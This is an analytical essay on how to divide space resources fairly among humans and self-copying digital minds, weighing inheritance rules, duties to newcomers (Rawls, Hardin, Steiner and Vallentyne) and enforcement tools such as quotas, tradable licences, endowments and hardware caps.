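The day passed in 2011 without any division. Drexler had relied on a treaty declaring space the common heritage of mankind, but that phrase comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which none of the countries that launch people into space has ratified. Homesteading has meanwhile become cheaper. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from roughly $50,000 on the space shuttle to less than $1,500.

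### Owners who are far away

Hal Finney, an American programmer, raised the most practical objection in 2001, in a mailing-list discussion of land rights. He began with Coase's theorem, which holds that if people can trade freely and without cost, resources end up in efficient use whoever owns them at first. By that standard, he wrote, even the Pope could divide everything up. But an owner on Earth may never learn that somebody has occupied her asteroid, whereas homesteaders live on their property and notice trespassers. Finney accepted that rewarding homesteaders could start a terrible race between replicators. He thought the race might happen anyway, and that deeds held on Earth would then be worthless against well-defended fortresses in space.

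Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an enforcer that travels with the settlers. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond, so punishing the conqueror afterwards would be useless. Every probe leaving the Solar System would therefore carry a superintelligent AI that stayed more powerful than anyone in the new colony. It would let the colonists govern themselves but stop them from sending probes to seize other people's resources. No further probe could leave without a copy of it.

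This answers Finney if every probe carries a nightwatchman, but a single unsupervised launch could restart the race. Forethought also admits that a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen would be disastrous, and that its support depends on strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code. The parties to a settlement would have to build these machines before the settlers left, when the parties would know least about what could go wrong.

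### A base year for emissions

Climate negotiators have discussed a smaller version of Drexler's plan. In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a London group co-founded by Aubrey Meyer, proposed Contraction and Convergence. Countries would agree on a falling limit for the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and over some decades each country's share would shift from one based on its current emissions to one based on equal amounts per person. Because equal amounts per person would reward population growth, the scheme allowed negotiators to fix a base year, after which additional people would not increase a country's share.

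In *One World* (2002), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that using a base year in the present disadvantages a country with many children and teenagers, because its population will grow for decades even if its couples have small families from now on. He proposed using the United Nations' forecast of each country's population in 2050 instead. If the allowance is two tonnes per person, a country forecast to have 150 million people gets 300 million tonnes. This total provides 2.5 tonnes per person if its population reaches only 120 million, and 1.5 if it reaches 200 million. Even in the second case, no other country has to emit less.

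Governments adopted neither version, so there is no evidence of how either would affect births. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did give rich countries fixed emissions limits that later population growth could not raise. But during the negotiations, Australia argued for lenient treatment partly because its population was growing quickly. It obtained a limit 8 per cent above its 1990 emissions, while most rich countries had to cut theirs.

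Singer's refinement suits human populations because demographers can forecast their growth fairly well and governments cannot easily change it. A community of digital minds, however, can choose its own growth rate. If it announced that it would double in size every year for a decade, and forecasters accepted this, it would be awarded about a thousand times its present share.

### How much would each person get?

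Bostrom and Shulman think all of humanity should benefit in a future where humans live alongside digital minds, and they suggest three minimums. The first is that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, perhaps 10 per cent, spread broadly. They find the case for each plausible, but weaker for the second than for the first, and weakest for the third.

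The table compares these shares with Drexler's, assuming 8.3 billion people and 20 billion reachable galaxies with roughly 100 billion stars each. The last column shows how many times the holder and her copies could double in number before each had only one star.

| Rule | Stars per person | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth each | 2 million | 21 |
| 10 per cent for existing humanity | 24 billion | 34 |
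| Everything (Drexler) | 240 billion | 38 |

Drexler's share is 120,000 times as large as the quadrillionth, but that allows only 17 more doublings of the population. Whether newcomers get a new share or part of an old one matters far more than the size of the shares. If "everybody" includes people created later, the promise of a quadrillionth each fails once there are more than a quadrillion people, which is also about 17 doublings away. If it means everybody alive on a fixed date, the promise can hold.

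Bostrom and Shulman also think the dead have some claim, since the living can still carry out their wishes. They find it very plausible that past generations should get more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation. If the dead got exactly 1 per cent of the 10 per cent, each of the roughly 109 billion people who have died would have about nine quadrillionths, nine times the minimum for the living. Somebody would have to manage these shares, and would control far more than any living individual.

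### The galaxies of *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) contains the most detailed recent plan. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people might divide the galaxies. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

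In the epilogue, people receive claims on space and can sell them, and the rich end up with many galaxies. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell. It also considers distributing only 10 per cent of the resources at first, with another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium.

Critics object that freezing existing shares makes the inequality of one decade permanent. If resources supply the computing power that keeps a mind running, they say, an owner of a thousand galaxies can live a thousand times as long as an owner of one. They add that people who expect a freeze will grab what they can beforehand and resist any safety measure that delays their gains. How much the difference in lifespan matters depends on whether living a thousand times as long is anything like a thousand times as good. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, because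 it applies to any fixed date that preserves existing wealth. An equal division gives people much less reason to grab resources beforehand, although communities could still try to increase their share by adding members.

A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement on the Alignment Forum, doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. The world's households own about $500 trillion, which is about $60,000 per claim. In the scenario, everyone also receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035, so few people would need to sell. This makes rapid concentration less likely, but some buyers could still become enormously rich by acquiring a small minority of the 8.3 billion claims.

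Equal shares also go to people whose plans others find repugnant. The same commenter doesn't want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values prevail, and that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than wars of religion. A third asks what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever. A dictator would be more dangerous if shares went to states rather than individuals, because he could hold his country's share permanently and its people would have no shares to take with them if they left.

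*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights will not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and dismisses the whole discussion as a failure of imagination. Defenders reply that AIs trained to obey the law and serve their users might leave existing property in place. The paper's objection is strong against people who expect company shares to automatically become ownership of galaxies, but weaker against a settlement, which already assumes an enforcer that can uphold whatever shares it recognizes.

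### Children, copies and heirs

An original can divide her share equally with her copies. Dividing shares with human children is more complicated because they have two parents and used to inherit when those parents died. If people stop dying, a couple with two children must divide two shares among four people, so shares halve in each generation even at a birth rate that once kept populations constant. The settlement must also specify when shares are transferred. A copy needs its part immediately, and a child needs hers by the age at which she may leave.

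Dividing inheritances among many children used to break up large fortunes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* says that a rich person with artificial wombs and robot nannies could have thousands or millions of children, but doubts that this would reduce inequality much, since other rich people would have few. It expects the sharpest inequality to be between generations. After a thousand years, eight billion people who never died would have been investing the whole time, while 92 billion born later would have little besides their basic income. Equal shares on Inheritance Day would not prevent this gap.

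Alaska has tried something close to an Inheritance Day. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, mostly to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Those alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol, and most received 100 shares in a regional corporation. People born after that date could get shares only by gift or inheritance. Congress later allowed shareholders to vote to issue new shares to them, and several regional corporations have done so, although this dilutes existing shares. Some of the new shares end when the holder dies.

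This suggests that people can accept a fixed date for decades and that those who benefit from it will sometimes relax it. But the shareholders were voting on their own children and grandchildren, whereas in the settlement A and B would be voting on C's children and grandchildren.

Repeated division can also make property unmanageable. From 1887 the US government divided many Native American reservations into plots owned by individuals, whose heirs inherited fractional shares of the undivided land. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners that earned $1,080 a year and cost an estimated $17,560 a year to administer. The owner of the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Software could keep such accounts for almost nothing, but millions of co-owners of a planet would still have to agree on how to use it. Shares in energy or computing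 power avoid this problem because each heir can use a portion separately.

### Selling what descendants would have had

Each of C's founders in the three-community example has an income of 0.4 units a year, and each mind needs 0.1 units a year for upkeep. If the interest rate is 5 per cent, a founder can sell 0.3 units of her yearly income to A and B for a single payment of 6 units (0.3/0.05). This would run 60 copies for a year. After that, the copies must live on their wages or on her remaining 0.1 units a year, which supports one mind. A and B have paid a fair price and owe nothing more, but the settlement now has 60 people who may be unable to pay for their own upkeep.

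Russia's privatization is the usual example used to argue against letting people sell their shares freely. In 1992 the government gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people, short of money during very high inflation, sold theirs for little, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. Free sale was only part of the cause, since company insiders got shares on special terms and well-connected banks acquired some of the largest firms cheaply in 1995.

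A settlement could forbid all sales. Alaska's law banned them for twenty years, and Congress then extended the ban until a corporation's own shareholders vote to end it. But a complete ban also stops useful trades, such as a digital community exchanging farmland for energy. The biblical law of the Jubilee permits sales but returns farmland every fiftieth year to the family that first held it, so a seller is really granting a lease, priced by the number of harvests left. Historians doubt whether anyone ever applied the law consistently, but its terms are attractive. At 5 per cent interest, a fifty-year lease on an income of 0.3 units a year is worth about 5.5 units, only 9 per cent less than an outright sale, and the income then returns to the founder's descendants.

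### Later rounds and a reserve

The Jubilee restores land to families whatever their size. Many Russian peasant communes before 1917 periodically redivided their land by household size, so a larger family could expect more. A settlement that releases resources in stages must choose between these two principles. Suppose it holds back part of the total for a century and then divides that part by headcount. If C keeps doubling every ten years, it will have 102,400 members against 200 in A and B together, and it will receive 99.8 per cent. Lenders who foresee this could finance C's growth. Counting all copies of one person as a single claimant would stop a community from increasing its share by copying one person many times, but not by raising many loyal children.

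If later rounds divide shares by descent from the original holders, nobody gains by multiplying, and there is still time to correct mistakes in the settlement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, and Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early. But under a temporary rule, communities may keep growing in the hope that the next rule will divide shares by population.

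Some newcomers have no ancestor with a share. Somebody may have created them illegally and disappeared, or the settlement may recognize their kind of digital mind as a person only after the fixed date. A reserve of a tenth of the 120 units could support 120 such minds. It would have to exclude anyone whose parent or original could be found, since C could otherwise use it up in a few years.

### Taking a share to another community

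If shares belong to communities, a person who leaves loses any claim to the community's share. Hutterite colonies work this way. A colony in Manitoba expelled some men after they joined another church, and the men asked for part of its assets. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing because all the property belonged to the colony.

If shares belong to individuals, people who leave a community can take their shares with them, but those from a fast-growing community have little to take. By year twenty, each member of C has 0.1 units, compared with 0.4 for each member of A. The table shows what happens if 200 of C's 400 members move to A.

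| Rule | Original members of A | Newcomers in A | Those who stay in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares stay with C, A pools its income | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Newcomers bring their shares, A pools its income | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Newcomers bring their shares and live on them | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If members lose their shares when they leave C, each departure makes the remaining members richer, so C has a reason to expel people and let its neighbours support them. Portable shares, which members take with them, remove this reason and prevent a community from keeping dissenters by threatening them with poverty. Portable shares are therefore the better rule for anyone who values the right to leave.

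They do not make A willing to open its borders. If A pools its income, as a monastery or commune might, its original members lose half of theirs in this example and would probably refuse to admit so many newcomers. They could instead let the newcomers live on their own 0.1 units each, but that would create a permanent poor class within A. People from A could move to C without this problem, because each would arrive with four times the local income.

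The enforcer could pay A to admit people. Keeping everyone in A at 0.4 would take 0.3 units a year for each newcomer, or 60 units for all 200, which is half of everything the settlement divides. If the money came from all three communities, A and B would again be paying for C's growth. C could not pay it alone, since its income is 40 units.

So if C may multiply as it likes and A keeps its original income, people from C cannot all join A on equal terms. A settlement could still guarantee a place in some community to anyone who brings enough for their own upkeep, perhaps by paying the host's administrative costs from the reserve. At year twenty, members of C each have exactly enough, but after C's population doubles once more, they would have only half of what they need.

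## Who owes new members their share?

If C doubles again after year twenty, half of its 800 members will lack upkeep unless someone else gives up resources. On one view, a new person has a claim on everyone's resources, as if she had been present at the first division. On the other, she has a claim only on the people who made her or on their community.

### Two societies with different birth rates

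The American philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known argument for the second view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines two societies of equal size and wealth, both growing quickly and both giving women equal rights. In the first, women do well in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the second, women freely hold religious and social values that favour large families, so the population keeps growing. Some decades later the first society is twice as wealthy as the second. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first to benefit the second, because both peoples were free and responsible for their own decisions.

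Rawls was answering Charles Beitz, who had argued in 1979 that societies with plentiful natural resources should compensate those without, and that trading countries owe one another still more. Rawls replied that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, citing Japan, which did well with few resources, and Argentina, which struggled despite having many. He also objected that a principle of global equality with no stopping point would tax the richer society for as long as any gap in wealth remained.

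He instead proposed a duty of assistance, which requires well-run societies to help others only until they can support decent institutions themselves. He wrote that a country must take care not to have more people than its land and economy can sustain, but that the duty "is in no way diminished" whether or not it does.

After ten years, C is in the position of Rawls's second society, with half as much per member as its neighbours. On his view A and B owe it nothing, even at year twenty, when each member of C has exactly enough for upkeep. If the duty of assistance covers upkeep, A and B must pay C 40 units a year by year thirty, half their income. By year 33 C's growth has absorbed their surplus, and everybody is at the Malthusian limit, as under the per-head rule.

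Rawls might not have accepted this extension. He described assistance as a way to help societies through a transition, and C had decent institutions before it grew. He also did not expect the problem to arise, since he believed almost every society has enough resources to become well-ordered if it governs itself sensibly. Where population pressure occurred, his remedy was equal justice for women. He cited figures from the economist Amartya Sen showing that the birth rate in Kerala fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under coercive limits. But women in Rawls's second society already have equal rights and choose large families anyway. The remedy would do even less to slow growth in a community of minds that copy themselves.

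### The lifeboat

In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin rejected even temporary help. He compared each rich nation to a lifeboat with fifty people aboard, room for ten more, and a hundred others swimming nearby. Taking everyone in would put 150 people in a boat built for sixty, and all of them would drown. Taking ten would use up the boat's safety margin and force the passengers to choose which ten. Hardin would admit nobody, and suggested that any passengers who felt guilty could give up their own places.

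Hardin thought population growth made sharing even more dangerous. In 1974 the United States had 210 million people, as did a group of seven poorer countries that included Pakistan and the Philippines. The American population was doubling every 87 years, and the population of the seven countries every 21. Hardin calculated that if they pooled their resources, each American would at first share with one other person, but after 87 years with more than eight.

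Those growth rates did not last. Fifty years later, the seven countries had fewer than 600 million people, about half the number that doubling every 21 years would have produced. That failed forecast is less reassuring about C, because C could keep doubling for as long as it obtained hardware.

A more important difficulty is that the settlement has room for twice as many members as it has at year twenty, so it is not yet a full lifeboat. Each member of A and B is occupying four seats. Limited capacity gives them a reason to keep some safety margin, but not to keep everything they have.

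Mandle (2004), in a blog post also called *Lifeboat Ethics*, points out that Hardin calls blame irrelevant but almost immediately complains that a world food bank would leave "slovenly rulers" with no motive to save. The two remarks are compatible, because help can encourage growth whether or not anyone deserves blame. If A and B always make up C's shortfall, C has less reason to stop growing. But this argument concerns the people who decide on growth, while the penalty falls largely on people who had no part in the decision.

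### What if the newcomer chose nothing?

Beitz, and later the British philosopher Simon Caney, objected to treating a people as if it were a single person who lives with the results of her choices. They argued that a child born in Rawls's second society, unlike someone who spends her own savings, is poor because of decisions that other people made before she existed.

Both are cosmopolitans, who hold that justice is ultimately about individuals, not societies. Rawls accepted that this was the real disagreement. If a transfer between two just societies would improve the life of the worst-off person in the world, a cosmopolitan has a reason to prefer it, but under Rawls's theory there is no reason to prefer either outcome.

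Cosmopolitans need not support equal shares for everyone. Armstrong's *Natural Resources*, though written by a global egalitarian, argues against dividing the benefits of natural resources equally. Its first principle is that each person should have access to the resources needed to meet her basic rights. In the example, this would require A and B to help C's members whenever 0.1 units was too little for a decent life. That could happen well before year twenty if basic rights cover more than bare upkeep.

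A defender of Rawls could reply that the newcomers have no complaint, because they would never have existed if C had not grown, and a life on 0.1 units may be well worth living. This argument shows at most that their makers did not harm them. It doesn't settle what they can claim now that they exist. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, hold that nobody has a duty to create a person, however wonderful her life would be, but that once she exists she has the same right to resources as anyone else.

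The claim that newcomers chose nothing is also weaker for some copies than for children. If an original agrees to divide her share with a copy, the copy remembers agreeing, so it seems reasonable to hold both of them to the bargain. This argument doesn't apply to children or to a copy made from a stolen recording, and it becomes less convincing as a copy grows apart from the person who made the decision.

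### Sending the bill to the creators

Hillel Steiner and the American legal theorist Bruce Ackerman both gave every new person an equal claim, so they seem to belong on the cosmopolitan side. In *Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (1987), Steiner suggested that each person's equal share of the value of natural resources could be paid all at once when they reach adulthood. Ackerman's *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) imagines a spaceship whose passengers divide a new world's supply of manna, a substance that can turn into any good. A million passengers with a million grains may have two million children if they invest well enough to have at least two million grains when the children grow up.

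Who must meet a newcomer's claim is a separate question from how large the claim is. In *Equal Justice* (1991), the legal philosopher Eric Rakowski argued that newcomers should get as much as those who took part in the original division, and that their parents should provide it because they are responsible for the newcomers' existence. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams named this view Parental Provision. It treats having children like other expensive choices, whose costs people should not pass on to others.

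Steiner and Vallentyne give the example of two people who have 30 units of resources each. If one of them uses up 20 units, he cannot ask for half of the remaining 40, because he had a right only to an equal share at the start and has already received it. If he keeps his 30 units but creates another adult, the newcomer also has a right to 30. The creator must hand over everything he has, because the neighbour's 30 are not available. If the third person had instead arrived through forces of nature, each of the three would have a right to 20.

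Steiner and Vallentyne assume for simplicity that new people appear fully grown, which is true of copies but not of children. For C, their rule is much stricter than an inherited share. Under an inherited share, a founder with 0.4 units can make three copies, leaving each of the four with 0.1. Under Steiner and Vallentyne's rule, her first copy has a right to the whole 0.4, so she cannot provide for a second. C's members could multiply only by earning or saving a full share for each newcomer.

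If C ignored the rule, its neighbours would again bear the burden, because Steiner and Vallentyne say that everybody else must provide a newcomer's share if her creators cannot be made to do so. Suppose each member of C makes one copy every ten years. At year twenty, 200 members have made copies and 200 have not. One way to apply the rule is to leave everyone who has made copies with bare upkeep and divide the rest equally among everyone else. The table compares the result with those of the other views.

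| View | A and B, year 20 | C, year 20 | A and B, year 30 | C, year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone owes newcomers an equal share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rawls, with assistance up to upkeep | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hardin: no help | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Creators owe a full share, others if they cannot pay | 0.25 | 0.1 for those who made copies, 0.25 for the rest | 0.13 | 0.1 for those who made copies, 0.13 for the rest |

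The last row is close to the first. Making creators liable protects A and B only if the creators can pay, and those who have made the most copies have the least left. Creators therefore have to meet the liability before they copy, as they would under an endowment requirement. John Stuart Mill defended a similar rule in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that the state may forbid couples to marry unless they can show that they have the means to support a family.

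Parental Provision also assumes that the parents started with a fair share. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, argues that people already disadvantaged by an unequal society should not have to bear the full burden of giving their children equality. If C had started with 20 units instead of 40, A and B could not blame all of its later poverty on growth.

### Do new members pay for themselves?

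The argument so far considers only the burden newcomers impose, but children grow up to pay taxes and support the old. In 1987 the philosopher Rolf George compared children to capital investments that parents pay for and everyone profits from. If he is right, people without children are free riders unless they help pay for raising other people's children.

Critics replied that receiving a benefit does not always create an obligation. Nozick had argued that neighbours who take turns running a radio programme for the whole street cannot demand a day's work from someone who merely listens. Casal and Williams added that parents and non-parents are not partners in a joint venture, and that parents seldom have children for the sake of strangers.

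Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, developed a version that avoids this objection. As Hohl explains it in a reply, *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, the state deliberately collects the benefits that parents produce and distributes them to everyone through taxes and pensions. This makes non-parents part of a common scheme, so parents can ask them to share its costs. Hohl objects that children will also draw on the welfare system, so parents may not add anything to it overall.

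Most of this debate is about the cost of raising children. Olsaretti's later chapter, *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, separates this cost from the cost of added members, which includes whatever new people can claim as adults. A copy needs no upbringing, so nearly all of its cost is of the second kind. Hohl assumes, as most contributors do, that society as a whole should bear this second cost, but that is the point in dispute for a settlement with copied minds.

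A copy can produce more than its upkeep and still leave other members worse off. Suppose a copy needs 0.1 units a year to run and produces 0.15. Under the per-head rule at year twenty, it takes 0.2 units from the others. Even if it gave them everything it produced, they would be 0.05 units worse off. Others gain only if what they receive from a newcomer, in taxes and in benefits the newcomer cannot charge for, exceeds what the newcomer takes from the common pool.

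A copy who earns her upkeep and has no claim on the pool needs no support, so nobody has to decide who owes it. The public-goods argument matters most for copies whose work is worth far more to others than their wages. If a researcher earns 0.05 units a year and her discoveries are worth a whole unit to the settlement, A and B would benefit from paying the remaining 0.05 of her upkeep. They would gain less from supporting her hundredth copy, which might only repeat what the others had found.

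A and B would also owe something if they taxed C's copies to fund their own basic income, because they would then be collecting the benefit on purpose. *Children as Public Goods* (Shields 2025) notes that theorists have asked who should share the costs of children but not how much they should pay. A reasonable upper limit is what each contributor gains, but Hohl's objection makes that hard to calculate for minds that do not die. Suppose a copy earns 0.15 units a year for ten years, spends 0.10 on upkeep and pays the other 0.05 in tax, until newer software replaces her. She may live for centuries, but the 0.5 units she has paid will cover only five years of her upkeep.

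Growth would also benefit some people and harm others. When copies bid wages down, owners of hardware and land profit and other workers lose. Mill called having many children in an overcrowded country a serious offence against everyone who lives by their labour. If A's landowners gained from C's growth while A's workers lost, fairness would require payment from the landowners, and perhaps compensation for the workers, rather than a charge on A as a whole.

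### A member of C who voted against growth

Rawls holds the second society responsible as a whole. He specifies that its women are not coerced, but even a free society is rarely unanimous. Suppose that 50 of C's 100 founders vote against growth and make no copies. The other 50 copy themselves until they number 350, so C still has 400 members at year twenty. If C pools its income, the opponents' share drops from 0.4 units each to 0.1, the same as that of the members who favored growth.

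David Miller, a British political philosopher, defends this sort of result in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). In his example, the workers who own a factory vote for a process that pollutes a river. He argues that the outvoted minority must help pay for the damage, because they share the firm's profits and had a fair chance to persuade the others. The members of C who opposed growth may have had a fair vote, but they did not profit from growth, which cost them three-quarters of their income. They could have left at the start, but only with nothing if shares belonged to the community.

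Steiner and Vallentyne reject collective responsibility altogether. They discuss a generation of ten people followed by one of twenty. Axel Gosseries, a Belgian philosopher, had tentatively suggested that each generation may use up half of the world's resources. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that justice holds between individuals, so each of the thirty people may use up a thirtieth, which gives the first generation only a third. By the same reasoning, a founder of C who made no copies has done nothing that a member of A has not, and should give up no more than that member does.

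But if each founder's line lives on its own share, the growing lines have 20 units for 350 people, or 0.057 each. They fall below upkeep at year twenty and need another 15 units from someone else, although C as a whole still has just enough.

| Who supports the growing lines | C's opponents of growth | Growing lines | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C, by pooling its income | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
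| Nobody else | 0.4 | 0.057 | 0.4 |
| Everyone who made no copies, in all three communities | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

Pooling protects A and B by placing the burden on people who did what they could to prevent the growth. The third arrangement treats those people like everyone else who made no copies, and guarantees the newcomers their upkeep. Each contributor gives up only 0.06 units at year twenty, but A and B have to start contributing earlier than if C had to exhaust its common income first.

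## How could an outside enforcer cap reproduction and copying?

Requiring people to provide for a mind before creating it would reduce disputes about who supports newcomers. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would accept such a rule if they could reproduce as fast as software can. They imagine people who can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. A few enthusiasts with no means of supporting their children would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Societies would probably then require parents to post a bond large enough to cover each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits.

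An enforcer could use either of these rules, limit the hardware that minds run on, or punish people who make illegal copies. The table compares what the enforcer would have to count under each option and how people would try to get round it.

| Instrument | What the enforcer counts | Who decides on new minds | How people would evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota per community | Members | The community's government | Hide members or build larger minds |
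| Tradable licences | New members | Anyone who holds a licence | Make unlicensed copies |
| Endowment requirement | Money set aside | Anyone who can pay | Pledge the same money twice or understate upkeep |
| Ceiling on hardware or energy | Machines or power | The community | Build secret machines |
| Penalties for illegal copies | Offences | Anyone willing to risk the penalty | Hide the copies or own nothing worth taking |

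### Quotas and the motive to delete

A quota sets a maximum number of members for each community, and the community's government decides who may have a child or make a copy. If a community splits, its parts must divide its quota. Otherwise, communities would again benefit from splitting.

The quota can limit living members or new ones, and both versions work badly when members do not die of old age. If the quota limits living members, a place opens only when somebody dies. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" digital minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. A quota on living members would add to this pressure, because each deletion would also free a place. If the quota limits new members, nobody gains a place by deleting anyone, but the total rises with every permitted copy. As a compromise, the settlement could reopen a dead member's place only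 after a long delay, such as fifty years.

A community could also obey its quota and still use far more resources than its neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom describe possible minds ranging from insect-like ones to a superintelligence with more computing throughput than all of humanity has today. If C has a quota of 400 minds, it could run 400 of the largest kind.

To count a community's members, the enforcer may have to look inside their thoughts, because the community could house unregistered members within the minds of registered ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, so protective rules might have to cover private thinking.

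### Licences that people can sell

In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in the right to have children. Each girl would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population constant. The certificate would be divided into units, and ten units would entitle a woman to one legal child. Boulding expected rich people and people who wanted large families to buy units from the poor, nuns and maiden aunts. The philosopher Patrick Suppes favoured one birthright per person, so that a couple could have two children without buying anything.

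*Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) reviews later amendments to Boulding's plan. David Heer pointed out in 1975 that the plan would stabilize the birth rate but not necessarily the population, which also depends on deaths and migration. He suggested that the government buy licences to adjust the total and to offset unlicensed births. If C made 30 illegal copies, the enforcer could buy and cancel 30 licences to keep the total within the limit. It would have to charge C for them, or A and B would again pay for C's growth.

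Boulding's certificates keep a population constant only because parents die. If nobody dies and each member makes one copy per generation, the population doubles every generation. A licence for digital minds should therefore be a permanent right to run one mind, which the enforcer can reissue only after that mind dies. This has the same danger as a quota on living members, so the delay would help here too.

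Many people object that a market in licences would favour the rich, but De la Croix and Gosseries find that this depends on the price of a licence. In their model, skilled and unskilled parents choose how much to consume, how many children to have and how much to spend on each child's education. Every child takes the same fraction of a parent's time, which costs skilled parents more in lost wages, so they have fewer children and spend more on each. The government then gives everyone the same number of licences.

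Suppose the enforcer gives each parent one tradable licence, and there are equal numbers of skilled parents and poorer, unskilled ones. If licences are cheap, unskilled parents might still have 1.2 children each and skilled parents 0.8, so unskilled parents buy licences from skilled ones. If licences are expensive, unskilled parents can end up having fewer children than skilled parents, because the price takes a larger share of their income. They then benefit from trade by selling their spare licences.

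The paper also fits the model to 158 countries, which had an average of 1.38 surviving children per person. Trade in licences widened the income gap between rich and poor countries when the target was 1.2 children per person, but a target of 1 made licences expensive enough for trade to narrow the gap. Incomes rose in every country under both targets because people with fewer children had more time to work. Poor countries gained most, and their gains were 50 per cent larger when countries received licences in proportion to their existing birth rates.

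These results measure income, so they leave out what people lose if they have fewer children than they wanted. They also depend on the time parents spend raising children, and copies don't need to be raised. The price of a licence to copy would depend mainly on what the copy could earn. If a copy earns 0.15 units a year and its upkeep costs 0.1 units a year, an investor who expects a 2 per cent return would pay up to 2.5 units for the licence (0.05/0.02).

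The first recipients of the licences would collect this money. Suppose the settlement issues 60 licences at year twenty, when A and B have 100 members each and C has 400. If it divides them by headcount, A and B get ten each and could sell them to C for a total of 50 units. If it divides them in proportion to recent growth, C gets all 60 and pays nothing. That would help the poorest community but also reward communities for multiplying before the scheme began. De la Croix and Gosseries would prevent this by using birth rates from a year before anyone had thought of the scheme.

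### Fifty units for every new mind

Under an endowment requirement, anyone who can fund a mind's future upkeep may create it. If upkeep is u units a year and the fund earns an annual return r, a fund of u/r can cover the upkeep indefinitely. With an upkeep of 1 unit and a return of 2 per cent, this is 50 units.

Population can then grow only as fast as members save to endow new minds. If each endowment is 50 units and each member saves 1 unit a year, fifty members can endow one new mind a year. The population would grow by 2 per cent a year and double every 35 years. For it to double in one year, each member would have to save 50 units, enough for fifty years of its own upkeep.

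Without further savings, the rule would have stopped C at 400 members, when its income just covered their upkeep.

Creators could also borrow the 50 units. At 2 per cent interest, the loan costs 1 unit a year, so lenders profit as long as a copy can earn more than 1 unit. Copying would stop at the same point without the rule, so an endowment requirement does not by itself keep wages above upkeep. But if wages later fall, the lender loses money while the copy keeps its upkeep. This protection works only if lenders cannot seize the endowment. The enforcer, or a trustee it supervises, should therefore hold the money, which would also prevent a creator from pledging the same 50 units for several minds.

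An endowment that looks sufficient today may not be enough later. The table shows how long 50 units would last if conditions changed right after the mind was created.

| Return | Upkeep per year | Endowment needed | How long 50 units last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 50 | Indefinitely |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 70 years |
| 0% | 1 | No sum is enough | 50 years |
| 2% | 1.2 | 60 | 90 years |
| 2% | 2 | 100 | 35 years |

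If upkeep rises by 1 per cent every year, the creator needs 100 units at the start instead of 50. If upkeep halves every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's growth model, about 3.2 units are enough. A community that wants to grow quickly therefore has a strong reason to predict falling upkeep. If upkeep instead stayed the same, 3.2 units would last little more than three years.

The enforcer should therefore make the forecast itself, and do so cautiously. It could also require creators to insure one another against bad luck, although this would not help much if returns fell for everyone at once. Digital minds have a further safeguard that children lack, since a mind that can afford only half of its usual upkeep could run at about half speed.

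### Limiting the hardware

An enforcer could instead limit how much energy or computing hardware each community uses, and let the community divide that amount among as many minds as it likes. A community with one megawatt could run 1,000 members on a kilowatt each, or 62,500 of the 16-watt emulations Hanson sketched. Under an inherited share, C could still grow by buying more energy with its earnings. A ceiling on use would prevent this unless communities could trade their allowances.

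The main advantage is that nobody has to count minds. The enforcer need not decide whether two synchronized copies are one person or two, or how to count a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as its neighbours. A community gains nothing under the ceiling by merging its members into giant minds, splitting them up or running them in turn. It can have a few rich members or many poor ones without reducing what other communities may use.

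Large violations would also be hard to hide. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, so the enforcer could detect a big secret installation from outside without reading its programs. Energy use is a better measure than the number of machines, because a newer machine may do the work of a hundred old ones.

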